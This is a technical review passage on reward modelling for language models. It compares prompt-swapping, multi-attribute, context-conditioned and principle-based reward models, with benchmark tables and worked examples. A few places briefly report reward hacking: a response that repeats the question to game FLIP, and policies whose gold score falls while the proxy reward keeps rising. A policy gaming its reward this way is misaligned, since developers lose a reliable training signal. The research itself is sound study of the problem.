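A separate test, which compared a response with a longer version that drifted off topic, fits the idea that CARP mainly tracks topic. The ordinary 9B model preferred the shorter response in 50% of cases, and the CARP model preferred it in 64%.

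### Inferring the instruction in words

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) also work backwards from the response but train no reward model. Their method, FLIP, gives a general-purpose language model only the response and has it infer the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one, measured by the F1 score. This score combines the share of inferred words that appear in the real instruction with the share of real words that the model recovered.

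They tested 13 small models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses and guessing is right 25% of the time. The table compares FLIP with the best result from asking the same models to judge the responses directly.

| RewardBench 2 subset | Best direct judging method | FLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factuality | 20.0% | 27.9% |
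| Precise instruction following | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 79.6% over direct judging, but this figure is relative, and the small judges mostly did worse than chance. In absolute terms, FLIP detected off-topic responses well but performed close to chance on everything else. Large models gained little even on the Focus subset, where GPT-4.1 went from 73.4% to 75.0%.

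The signal was still useful for training a policy. With Qwen3-1.7B supplying the reward, a policy's average score on five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 with FLIP and to 63.5 with direct judging. An obvious way to hack the FLIP reward is to repeat the question in the response. When Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into losing responses, FLIP became less accurate but was still more accurate than the direct judges.

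### When the prompt-free part is real quality

RRM and the reordering method both treat prompt-free reward as a bias to reduce, and CARP is meant to filter out whatever doesn't reflect the prompt. But part of the prompt-free reward is response-only merit. Suppose D1 is a clear account of Pavlov's dogs and D2 contradicts itself. Under the cat prompt, RRM labels them a tie. Under their own prompt, D1 deserves to win, for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Mao and colleagues' reordering method would measure a large prompt-free gap in favour of D1 and postpone the pair, just as it would if D1 were merely longer.

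The tie is defensible because neither account helps someone who asked about the cat. Both methods also keep the original pairs, so a reward model can still learn that clear responses beat muddled ones, though it may learn this less well.

The drop in reasoning accuracy that Liu and colleagues found, from 94.6% to 90.6%, could be a sign that real quality is being lost, since a proof that contradicts itself is faulty under any prompt. They suggest instead that surface features matter less in mathematics and code, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline. However, RRM improved reasoning in both later replications on similar data, from 78% to 82% for Mao and colleagues' Llama model and from 82.9% to 91.4% for Lu and colleagues' 9B model. Leaving out the ties, where the assumption is most explicit, also made little difference to the policies. The objection is therefore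 sound in principle, but there is no consistent evidence that the loss of quality has done much harm. A direct test would pair responses with garbled copies and check whether the trained reward model still preferred the clean versions.

### When the right response is a refusal

Contextual appropriateness includes whether to answer at all, and the more relevant response can be the wrong one. If a user asks for instructions to make a weapon, a harmful answer closely matches the request, while "I can't help with that" could be a response to thousands of other prompts.

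Lu and colleagues therefore switch off CARP's signal when the winning response has a much higher error than the losing one. In the 9B model's training data, this affected about 7% of pairs. The threshold makes a large difference to their 2B model:

| 2B reward model | Accuracy on safety |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 83.2% |
| CARP, threshold so high that the signal almost always applies | 65.7% |
| CARP, best threshold | 79.1% |

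Even the best threshold recovers only part of the loss, and it depends on knowing which response the rater chose. Only the human label indicates that a refusal was right, and CARP just avoids counteracting that label.

RRM has a similar problem, although it's harder to see from its rules. Suppose the data contain two dangerous requests, and the raters preferred a refusal each time. Shuffling could pair the first request with its own harmful answer and the refusal written for the second. RRM would then label the harmful answer the winner, because only that answer was written for the prompt. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that RRM improved accuracy on safety, while Lu and colleagues' version lost 9 points at 9B and 14 at 2B. Lu and colleagues used a tenth as much original data and had to adapt the ties to a different kind of reward model, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

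Wang and colleagues leave the safety questions out of their RewardBench 2 results because the correct response to them is to refuse. They suggest reversing the reward for unsafe requests, so that a close match counts against the response. But someone would first have to decide which requests are unsafe, which is the judgement about appropriateness that the reward was supposed to capture.

### When the audience is missing from the prompt

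None of these methods can distinguish the physics forum from the children's tutor if the prompt is just "Explain Schrödinger's cat". RRM trains the reward model to prefer both explanations to a pancake recipe, but leaves the original choice between them unchanged. Mao and colleagues' prompt-related gap measures how the preference for A changes with the topic, and CARP compares each explanation with the same prompt embedding.

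FLIP could even penalise a response for suiting its audience. Given the simple explanation, a model might infer the instruction "Explain Schrödinger's cat to a child". This contains all three words of the real prompt plus three extra ones, so the F1 score is 0.67. A generic explanation would score 1 if the model inferred the exact prompt from it.

These methods are more likely to work if the setting is written down. When a prompt includes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), FLIP takes the user's message as given and infers only the system prompt. A response recognisably written for children could then earn a higher reward under instructions for a children's tutor. The benchmark results above don't show how well this works for audiences or roles.

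In their most relevant experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the question and both responses but added an instruction to be as short or as long as possible, so that the losing response became the winner. They mixed these examples with ordinary ones. RewardBench accuracy was 46.4% with ordinary training and 51.6% with reordering, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the added examples. Reordering protected the model from the conflicting labels, but largely by prioritizing the original pairs. RewardBench doesn't show whether the model learned to follow the length instructions.

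Swapping prompts therefore isolates task fit better than contextual appropriateness. It also isolates topical relevance better than correctness, because a reward model can usually detect a random swap from the topic alone.

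## Scoring attributes separately

Swapping prompts changes the examples that a reward model learns from, but each human label is still a single overall judgment. Developers can instead have raters score every response on several attributes and train the reward model to predict each score. They can then choose how much weight to give each attribute, and could in principle choose different weights for the physics forum and the children's tutor.

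### From ratings to a reward

A multi-attribute reward model has several outputs, called heads, where an ordinary one has a single output. Each head turns the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a score for one attribute. If raters gave a response the scores s₁ to s_K and the heads predict p₁ to p_K, the loss is the squared error:

loss = (p₁ − s₁)² + … + (p_K − s_K)²

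Fitting numerical scores in this way is called regression. Suppose raters gave A, the technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4 for correctness and 4 for complexity. If the heads predict 3 and 4, the loss is 1, and training raises the correctness prediction. Each response has its own target on a fixed scale, so the scores for a prompt can't all shift by an arbitrary constant, as they can in a Bradley–Terry model.

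Policy training and best-of-N still need a single number, which developers usually get from a weighted sum:

reward = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K

Suppose the simple explanation, B, scores 3.5 for correctness and 1 for complexity. Complexity counts slightly in an explanation's favor on the forum, but against it with the tutor.

| Setting | Weight on correctness | Weight on complexity | Reward for A | Reward for B |
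| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics forum | 1 | 0.3 | 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 | 3.5 + 0.3 = 3.8 |
| Children's tutor | 1 | −0.5 | 4 − 2 = 2.0 | 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0 |

The order reverses although the attribute scores stay the same, so here the weights, rather than either attribute, capture contextual appropriateness. Someone has to supply the weight of −0.5.

A single set of weights for both settings would hide the effect. If the weight on correctness stays at 1, the 0.41-point gap that best fitted the earlier mix of forum and tutor labels corresponds to a weight of about −0.03 on complexity. That weight would make raters seem almost indifferent to complexity, although they prefer more of it in one setting and less in the other. The same kind of cancellation could partly explain the weak correlation between complexity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, although Wang and colleagues interpret that correlation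 to mean that complexity had little influence on raters.

### The HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA changed its approach to attributes over the HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced the five attributes that HelpSteer2 later reused. After running into limitations with an older public dataset, NVIDIA collected HelpSteer for SteerLM, a method that trains a language model to write responses with requested attribute scores. HelpSteer2-Preference then added comparisons and written reasons to the ratings. The latest dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has no attribute ratings.

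| Dataset | What raters recorded | Size | Raters per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 37,120 responses | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | The same five attributes | 21,362 responses | At least 3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | A preference from −3 to 3 and a written reason | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Usually 3 to 5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | A preference from −3 to 3 and a written reason | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 |

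The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness, one of the five attributes, as the overall quality rating, so its score combines several aspects of quality even though it is given separately. Correctness also includes completeness.

With the same 70-billion-parameter base model, training on HelpSteer gave a RewardBench accuracy of 66.1%, and training on HelpSteer2 gave 88.8%. HelpSteer2 also had stronger responses and different prompts, so the gain isn't due only to the extra raters. Even in the final version of HelpSteer2, raters agreed less on verbosity and complexity (weighted κ of 0.55 and 0.43) than on helpfulness and correctness (0.79 for both). The attribute that best distinguishes the two cat explanations is therefore one of the least reliably measured.

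To train policies, Wang and colleagues combined the HelpSteer2 scores as

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

These weights were chosen because they best separated better responses from worse ones on RewardBench. Complexity and verbosity have zero weight, and the other weights are the same for every prompt. This reward can favour B for a child only if the helpfulness, correctness or coherence scores already reflect the audience.

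### Regression and Bradley–Terry training compared

Wang and colleagues had both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so they could compare the two training methods on closely matched data. They started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
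| Bradley–Terry, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, strength as a required margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then the multiplied Bradley–Terry loss | 93.7% |

Preference strength can either multiply the loss or set a margin between the scores. If a rater finds one response much better (strength 3) and the model already scores it one point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31. Multiplying by strength raises it to 0.94. The margin version subtracts 3 from the gap before calculating the loss, which gives 2.13 and pushes the model to separate the scores by at least about three points.

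The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch had almost equal accuracy, at 93.0% and 92.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than using all the information in them. Combining both kinds of label worked better than using either alone, and extrapolating the change between the last two training stages raised accuracy to 94.1%.

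The helpfulness-only model's small advantage weakens one argument for separate attribute scores. The HelpSteer2 paper suggested that predicting verbosity separately would help a reward model distinguish wordiness from quality, but the extra heads didn't improve overall accuracy here. RewardBench has a single right answer for each pair, though, so it can't show whether the heads would help a developer rerank responses for a new audience.

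Regression is also more practical for filtering data across prompts, because its scores are on a fixed scale. By contrast, the rewards from the best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

### The move to preferences and written reasons

HelpSteer3-Preference was mainly an attempt to cover more kinds of task. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. Wang and colleagues don't argue against attribute ratings in that paper, but the earlier comparison suggests why they used preferences. Raters often preferred one of two responses with equal helpfulness scores, and Bradley–Terry models trained on preferences derived from such scores had performed relatively poorly. With a single reward, developers also don't have to choose weights for attributes that may conflict.

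NVIDIA added the written reasons to make the data easier to interpret. A reason could show whether a rater chose a response for its accuracy or its suitability, but training on the reasons didn't help. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a model that learned to write the reason before naming the better response reached 88.1% on RewardBench, while one that learned only to name the better response reached 90.0%. Wang and colleagues think the model may learn what makes a response preferable more effectively on its own than from people's explanations, but they caution that the dataset was small and the written reasons were free-form. Another possible explanation is Wu's finding that people will defend choices they never made. The Bradley–Terry reward models in HelpSteer3-Preference use only the direction and strength of each preference.

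Dropping the attribute scores doesn't remove the need to weigh attributes. That job moves to the instructions for raters. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines set a fixed order of priority:

1. following the prompt's instructions
2. correctness
3. formatting
4. clarity

If two responses are otherwise tied, raters should prefer the shorter one. A rater following this order would choose cat explanation A, because it is slightly more correct and the prompt doesn't mention a child. Nobody could later change the order for the tutor by adjusting a weight.

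Raters of the programming data in HelpSteer3-Preference had to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on this data was then tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct response with one containing an error. It was right on 94.0% of the easy pairs, where the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% on the hard pairs, where the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted. Wang and colleagues note that the benchmark's code problems test only correctness, as programming competitions do. A preference for well-presented code is reasonable for a company's shared codebase but can be misleading in a competition, and a single reward score can't show which setting it suits.

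### ArmoRM's gate

A developer with separate attribute scores can vary their weights with the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that does this. It was designed this way because safety should count for more when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer than when a user asks for help with mathematics.

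They trained ArmoRM in stages:

1. They took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and froze it.
2. They added 19 attribute heads and fitted them by regression to ratings from eight datasets. Each response had ratings for only some attributes, so the loss skipped the missing ones.
3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score. For each attribute, they chose the multiple that removed its correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.
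4. They trained a small neural network, the gate, to produce 19 weights from the prompt. It learned from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss while everything else stayed frozen.

The final reward is the sum of the adjusted scores, each multiplied by its weight from the gate. The effective direction of ArmoRM's full reward in the model's internal representation changes with the prompt, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, doesn't describe that reward with one fixed direction.

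On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from. Most of the gain came from difficult chat pairs (65.1% to 76.8%) and reasoning (86.4% to 97.3%). However, ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and preferences, and Wang and colleagues don't report a version with fixed weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's contribution.

The gate could not produce the tutor's weights in the cat example, because its weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A scores higher than B on both correctness and complexity, so every allowed combination favours A. The verbosity adjustment could change the order, but it would do so because B is shorter, not because it is simpler.

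Adding a simplicity score, equal to 4 minus complexity, would solve this. A would get 0 and B would get 3. With weights of 2/3 on correctness and 1/3 on simplicity, A's reward would be 2.67 and B's would be 3.33. But the developer would have to anticipate that some users want the low end of the complexity scale and include a head for it. None of ArmoRM's 19 heads measures simplicity of language.

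Its other limitation is that the gate receives only the prompt and any earlier conversation. Like the prompt-swapping methods, it can't distinguish the forum from the tutor unless that text reveals the setting. A system prompt that mentions ten-year-olds would at least let it produce different weights. Whether it learned to do so depends on its training preference pairs, and the RewardBench results don't test this.

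### Training on preferences and attributes together

Preference labels are plentiful but combine all attributes into one judgment, while the more detailed ratings of individual attributes are scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both. Their model, SMORM, is one language model with a preference head and several attribute heads. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs plus the squared error on rated responses. The two datasets don't need to share prompts or responses.

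After training, the developer can use the preference head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of both. A simple average of the attribute heads gives verbosity and complexity the same positive weight as correctness. In the cat example, averaging correctness and complexity gives A a reward of 4 and B a reward of 2.25 in both settings.

#### The theory

The first theorem concerns the relation between the two kinds of score. Under certain assumptions, there are constants c and ε such that

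average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

Zhang and colleagues infer that a response with a high preference score must also have reasonably good attribute scores. They use this to explain why the preference head works well by itself.

The guarantee can be weak. If c = 1 and ε = 3, a preference score of 4 guarantees only an average attribute score of 1, and one attribute could still be very poor. The theorem also assumes that the model's internal features are bounded. This bounds both scores, so a large enough ε always satisfies the inequality, and the result is informative only if ε is small.

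It also assumes that preference scores and attribute scores are positively related overall, which is reasonable if every attribute is desirable. But the tutor's raters prefer B to A, even though the correctness and complexity scores add up to 4.5 for B and 8 for A. A dataset full of such pairs would violate the assumption.

The second theorem is that joint training gives both heads a lower expected squared error than separate training when there is enough data. A supporting lemma shows that if the errors in the scores are small, the errors in predicted preferences are small too. Intuitively, both datasets provide information about the same underlying language model, so each helps to estimate the parameters that both tasks use. The proof assumes that one set of parameters for the shared model is right for both tasks.

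#### Accuracy and optimisation

With Mistral-7B and HelpSteer2, training on 40,000 preference pairs as well raised the RewardBench score for the average of the attribute heads from 66.0%, when they were trained alone, to 79.9%. The preference head improved from 68.5% to 77.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an ArmoRM-style gate for the 7B model. It scored 89.0% with the same base model and datasets, nine points more than the equal average. This suggests that the choice of weights matters, although fixed weights that ignored verbosity might have produced much of the gain. They highlight that this model beat a 70B model trained on HelpSteer2, but it did so by only 0.2 points and was also trained on the additional preference pairs.

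To test for reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and optimised a policy against each, using prompts from a different dataset. They optimised by both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, with N up to 405. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the "gold" score.

- GRM, which adds a text-writing objective to reward-model training, had rising gold scores with reinforcement learning but falling ones with best-of-N.
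- ODIN, which separates only length, showed the opposite pattern.
- Averaging a separately trained preference model and attribute model beat both of these, but did worse than the ordinary reward model with best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model.
- SMORM achieved the highest gold scores with both methods.

In a second test, the prompts came from the same source as the reward models' training data. The ordinary model's gold score eventually fell during reinforcement learning even as its own score kept rising, while SMORM's gold score continued to rise. When the reward models were based on the larger Mistral-7B and the prompts came from a different dataset, the ordinary model and GRM showed no clear hacking, but SMORM still outperformed GRM.

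These results are good evidence that attribute ratings can make a reward model harder to exploit, at least for small models and as judged by another reward model. They are weaker evidence for keeping the scores separate, because the preference head alone did about as well as the average of all the heads. The attributes therefore seem to have helped by improving the shared model during training. A developer who uses only the preference head gets a more robust overall score but has no attribute weights to adjust for the tutor.

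### Attributes that nobody rated

Developers have to choose the attributes before collecting ratings, and the weights can't recover a quality that no attribute measures. ArmoRM's heads cover the five HelpSteer attributes, five general attributes from another dataset, five for code, one for safety and three overall scores. None measures whether a response suits its audience, role or occasion. A misjudged joke in a letter of condolence would probably lower only an overall score such as helpfulness, without showing why.

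Even formatting, which ranks third in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, is missing from the five HelpSteer attributes.

Correlated ratings also make the weights hard to interpret. When correctness and helpfulness ratings are almost the same, a gate can move weight from one to the other with little effect on how responses are ranked. ArmoRM keeps several similar attributes as separate heads because different judges rated them. For example, HelpSteer's correctness scores come from people, while the truthfulness scores from the UltraFeedback dataset come from GPT-4. A large weight on truthfulness is therefore weak evidence that truthfulness in particular determined the reward.

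### Scales with no better end

More correctness is nearly always better, but a developer has to know the setting to tell whether more complexity or verbosity is better. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a complexity score of 0 means language that children can understand and a 4 means that an expert could have written the response, and either can be ideal.

When generating responses with SteerLM, NVIDIA's researchers originally requested scores of 4 for both complexity and verbosity. For HelpSteer2, whose responses were about three times as long as the earlier dataset's, they found that requesting 2 for both worked better. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering a language model without retraining it, aims for lower verbosity and higher helpfulness and coherence. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) treats neither end of a scale as better and uses different combinations of HelpSteer2 scores as targets.

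Verbosity is a partial exception to the claim that appropriateness is only in the weights. Under the guidelines, raters judge length against what the user would expect given the prompt. In one example, a user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments and wants a yes or no. The response "No" gets a verbosity score of 0, while a single full sentence gets 2. Two responses of equal length can therefore receive different scores under different prompts, so the score depends on context, but only as far as the prompt reveals it.

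A weight also can't express a preference for the middle of a scale. Under the tutor's weights, simpler is always better. Suppose a third explanation, C, uses baby talk and scores 3.1 for correctness and 0 for complexity. Its reward is 3.1, slightly more than B's 3.0, although it is less correct and too simple for a ten-year-old. The developer could instead set a target for complexity and penalise the squared distance from it:

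reward = correctness − 0.3 × (complexity − target)²

| Setting | Target complexity | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics forum | 4 | 4.0 | 0.8 | −1.7 |
| Children's tutor | 1 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

B now ranks higher for the tutor, and A ranks higher on the forum. The target still has to come from someone who knows the audience or from a description of the setting, because it can't be derived from the attribute scores.

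## Judging responses against a stated context or rule

Developers can also write down the context and give it to the reward model along with the prompt. A reward model given "The user is ten years old" could then score the simple explanation of Schrödinger's cat above the technical one. Developers could instead state a rule, such as "The response avoids technical terms", and have the reward model judge whether a response follows it. Both approaches require a reward model that uses the text it's given, and someone has to choose the right context or rule.

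### Choosing a context before judging

Pitis and colleagues split preference modelling into two steps: choose a context, then judge the responses within it. A prompt usually leaves several contexts open, so they treat the overall advantage of response A over response B as an average:

Δ(x) = p(z₁ | x) · Δ(x, z₁) + p(z₂ | x) · Δ(x, z₂) + …

Δ(x, z) is how much better A is than B in context z, and p(z | x) is the probability of that context given the prompt. Suppose A is one point better on the physics forum and three points worse for the children's tutor, and 60% of requests come from the forum. The average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so B is better overall. Bradley–Terry training on this pair would still favour A, because 60% of the labels do.

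The split also shows where errors come from. Suppose the right context is c, but the reward model works with a guess, ĉ. Writing Δ̂ for the model's estimates,

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the correct context. The second is how much its estimate changes when it assumes the wrong context. In the example, the true advantage for the tutor is −3. If the model estimates −2 when given the tutor context but +1 when it assumes the forum, its total error is 4 points, of which 1 comes from poor judgement and 3 from the wrong context.

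A more specific context makes responses easier to judge, but the context itself is harder to choose. In the extreme case, if the context were "The preferred response is B", judging would be trivial, but choosing the context would be as hard as the original problem of deciding which response is preferred.

### Reversing the preference

Pitis and colleagues built the reasonable preference reversal (RPR) dataset to test the judging step alone. In this dataset, changing the stated context reverses which of two responses is better. It has 10,167 paired examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

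One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers nutrition and history, and the second covers the pizza industry. In one scenario, a student needs the essay for a nutrition class. In the other, the student is preparing for a business competition.

Since each response wins once and loses once, its length, fluency and general quality can't predict the winner. A reward model that doesn't use the context will be right exactly half the time, however well it scores writing. The data therefore isolate whatever depends on the context, which includes appropriateness but is somewhat broader. In the pineapple example, the context mostly changes what the essay should be about, which is close to task fit.

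Each context is either a criterion, which states directly what matters, such as a formal and technical tone, or a scenario, which describes the situation and leaves the model to work out what matters. The table also includes Multifaceted Bench, another team's dataset that uses system prompts as contexts.

| Model, given the context | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
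| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same Mistral model, fine-tuned on RPR | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) as a judge | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Human check on 100 examples | 97% | 95% | – |

Without the context, every model scored between 49% and 52% on RPR, as intended. With the context, the existing models scored much higher, but their scores dropped by 10 to 15 points when they had to infer the criterion from a scenario, which is closer to real settings.

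The fine-tuned model's near-perfect RPR scores are less impressive than they look because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training and test data by the same procedure, and Pitis and colleagues deliberately kept the examples easy to judge once the context was known. The 11-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that training on reversals teaches a model to use context in general.

### When reward models ignore the context

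Pitis and colleagues also gave models contexts that should have overridden their usual preferences. In one, the conversation was a game of nonsense and ratings were supposed to be random. In another, the request was for bad examples, and poor responses were supposed to get higher ratings.

On the Preference Bench dataset, the ordinary Mistral model agreed with the normal labels 92% of the time when given sensible contexts, 81% when told to rate at random, and 51% when told to reward poor responses. Fine-tuning on RPR lowered the last two figures to 54% and 29%. A model that fully followed the instruction to reward poor responses would have scored around 8%, so even the fine-tuned model kept some of its general preference for good responses.

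The other experiments show how much accuracy depends on having the right context. One used 1,000 real comparisons from the public site Chatbot Arena. These had no recorded context, so GPT-4 guessed one from the prompt and responses, which raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was also shown which response the user had chosen, but a context based on the user's choice may simply reveal the answer.

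A context that stays the same across many prompts may be easier to infer. The team invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test set as each user would. They also inferred each profile from a few training examples labelled the same way. Average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from 2 examples, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the real profile. People will probably label less consistently than a language model playing a role.

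All of these experiments measure how well reward models predict preferences. Pitis and colleagues didn't train a policy with the fine-tuned model.

### Newer tests with audiences and users

Reward models still have trouble with this kind of judgement. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 requests, with the responses varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then rewrote the request for each response to make that response the best fit. In one set of responses defining "armed robbery", a formal, terse definition suits a request for precise legal wording, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

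The best of 24 reward models picked the right response out of four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In head-to-head comparisons, the best model, Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, was right 70% of the time. It was also one of the models that almost always identified the right prompt among random ones in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, so identifying the topic of a request is evidently much easier than identifying its audience.

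Zhou and Li also checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so the models couldn't succeed on those prompts by rejecting wrong answers. No model in their main comparison picked the right response on those prompts more than 42% of the time. Researchers inspected a fifth of the data, but the labels come from the way the prompts were generated, and people might not agree with all of them.

Performance is also limited when the context describes a user. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), reward models received a user's values and stylistic preferences. The best accuracy was 75%, although the examples were chosen so that full information was enough to get them all right. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter check for models that learn a user's taste from earlier choices. The check reverses those choices without changing any responses, then counts how often a correct prediction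 flips.

Research on robots suggests that a model may need less data if it learns the stable part of a preference separately. In an example from *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), a robot's distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot, but the person's preference for safety over speed stays the same. The paper's method learns this preference separately from how important each feature is in a given context. With simulated users, it needed a tenth as many comparisons as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. The method resembles using fixed attribute scores with weights that depend on the setting.

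### Declining when the documents have no answer

Sometimes the context determines whether the model should answer at all. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and a language model answers from them. If the documents don't contain the answer, the appropriate response is to say so, even if the model could write a plausible answer from memory.

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) converted an existing question-answering dataset into preference pairs for judging responses against a set of documents. When the documents contained the answer, the preferred response was relevant and supported by them, and the rejected response was irrelevant or unsupported. When a key passage was missing, the preferred response declined to answer and the rejected one answered anyway. These missing-passage cases, about a tenth of the 4,000 training pairs, are hard because the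 remaining passages are often about the right subject.

The ContextualJudgeBench benchmark includes pairs in which one response answers and the other declines. The last column below is the average of the other two.

| Reward model | Correct when the documents contain the answer | Correct when they don't | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 8B | 92.8% | 8.0% | 50.4% |
| Skywork, 27B | 88.8% | 23.2% | 56.0% |
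| RAGferee, 12B | 92.0% | 82.8% | 87.4% |
| RAGferee, 24B | 92.4% | 81.6% | 87.0% |

A model that always preferred an answer to a refusal would average 50%, so the smaller Skywork model was hardly using the documents to choose between the two. Its 92.8% in the first column would look excellent on its own. The benchmark exposes this problem the way preference reversal does, by including cases where the usual preference is wrong.

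When Coman and colleagues trained the 24B model on the same kind of pairs without the documents, its accuracy on the whole benchmark fell from about 75% to 57%. The specialised models weren't better at everything. The 24B one scored 65.3% at judging whether a summary was complete, while the smaller Skywork model scored 72.9%. These scores are all for reward models, so they don't show whether a policy trained with RAGferee would decline to answer at the right times.

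### Turning written feedback into yes/no questions

A context describes a situation, while a rule says what to look for. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, train a reward model that can be asked about any rule. They start from about 41,000 pairs of responses for which NVIDIA's raters had written short comments, and extract rules, which they call principles, in three steps:

1. A language model reads each comment and lists principles such as "clarity" or "includes inline comments". It marks whether the response satisfies each one and cites the supporting words.
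2. The researchers drop principles without real support in the comment, those that are only partly satisfied, and "helpfulness", which is an overall verdict.
3. They keep a principle only if every other rater of that response mentioned something similar.

The last step reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after combining the raters' versions. Three volunteers checked samples, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and its yes/no answer 89% of the time. The filter removes careless comments, but it also removes a point about the audience if only one rater thought of it.

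The reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". The reward is

log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90%, the reward is about 2.2. For the tutor, a developer could ask whether a response uses language a ten-year-old would understand, without first collecting ratings for that attribute.

The table compares this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. The researchers chose a suitable principle for each category of a benchmark.

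| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Yes/no, with a suitable principle | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Yes/no, always asked about accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% | – |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly measure correctness. Asking only about accuracy gives more than half of the gain on RM-Bench and about a quarter of the gain on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues made PrincipleBench to test other principles, such as clarity and avoiding repetition. In each of its 487 pairs, three raters agreed that one response satisfied the principle and the other didn't.

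The Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5% on PrincipleBench without being given any of the principles. The response that satisfies a principle is usually the better one overall, so a model can score well by judging general quality alone. Correlated ratings cause the same problem, and a benchmark could avoid it by including pairs in which the response that satisfies the principle is otherwise worse. Also, none of PrincipleBench's seven principles concerns an audience or role.

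Wang and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen3-32B, using a slower version of the reward model that reasons before answering. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a general benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, and its scores on two other benchmarks also improved. The policy wasn't given the principles used to score its responses. These benchmarks don't test whether a response suits a stated audience, so the results show only that the feedback can make a policy better in general.

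### One quality factor behind many criteria

Developers increasingly train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge marks each criterion as satisfied or not, and the reward is usually the total number of points. If the criteria measured different things, the pattern of marks would hold much more information than the total.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, examine this with a method from educational testing. They assume that each response has a single quality, z, and that it satisfies a criterion with probability

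P = Φ( a(z − b) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty, b, is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of passing, and a measures how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. If a = 1, a response of quality 1 passes a criterion of difficulty 0 about 84% of the time and one of difficulty 2 about 16% of the time.

Under this model, two criteria should be unrelated once the response's quality is known. Yazdani and colleagues found that, across medical, scientific and general rubrics, the fitted quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Much of the remaining dependence came from criteria with similar wording.

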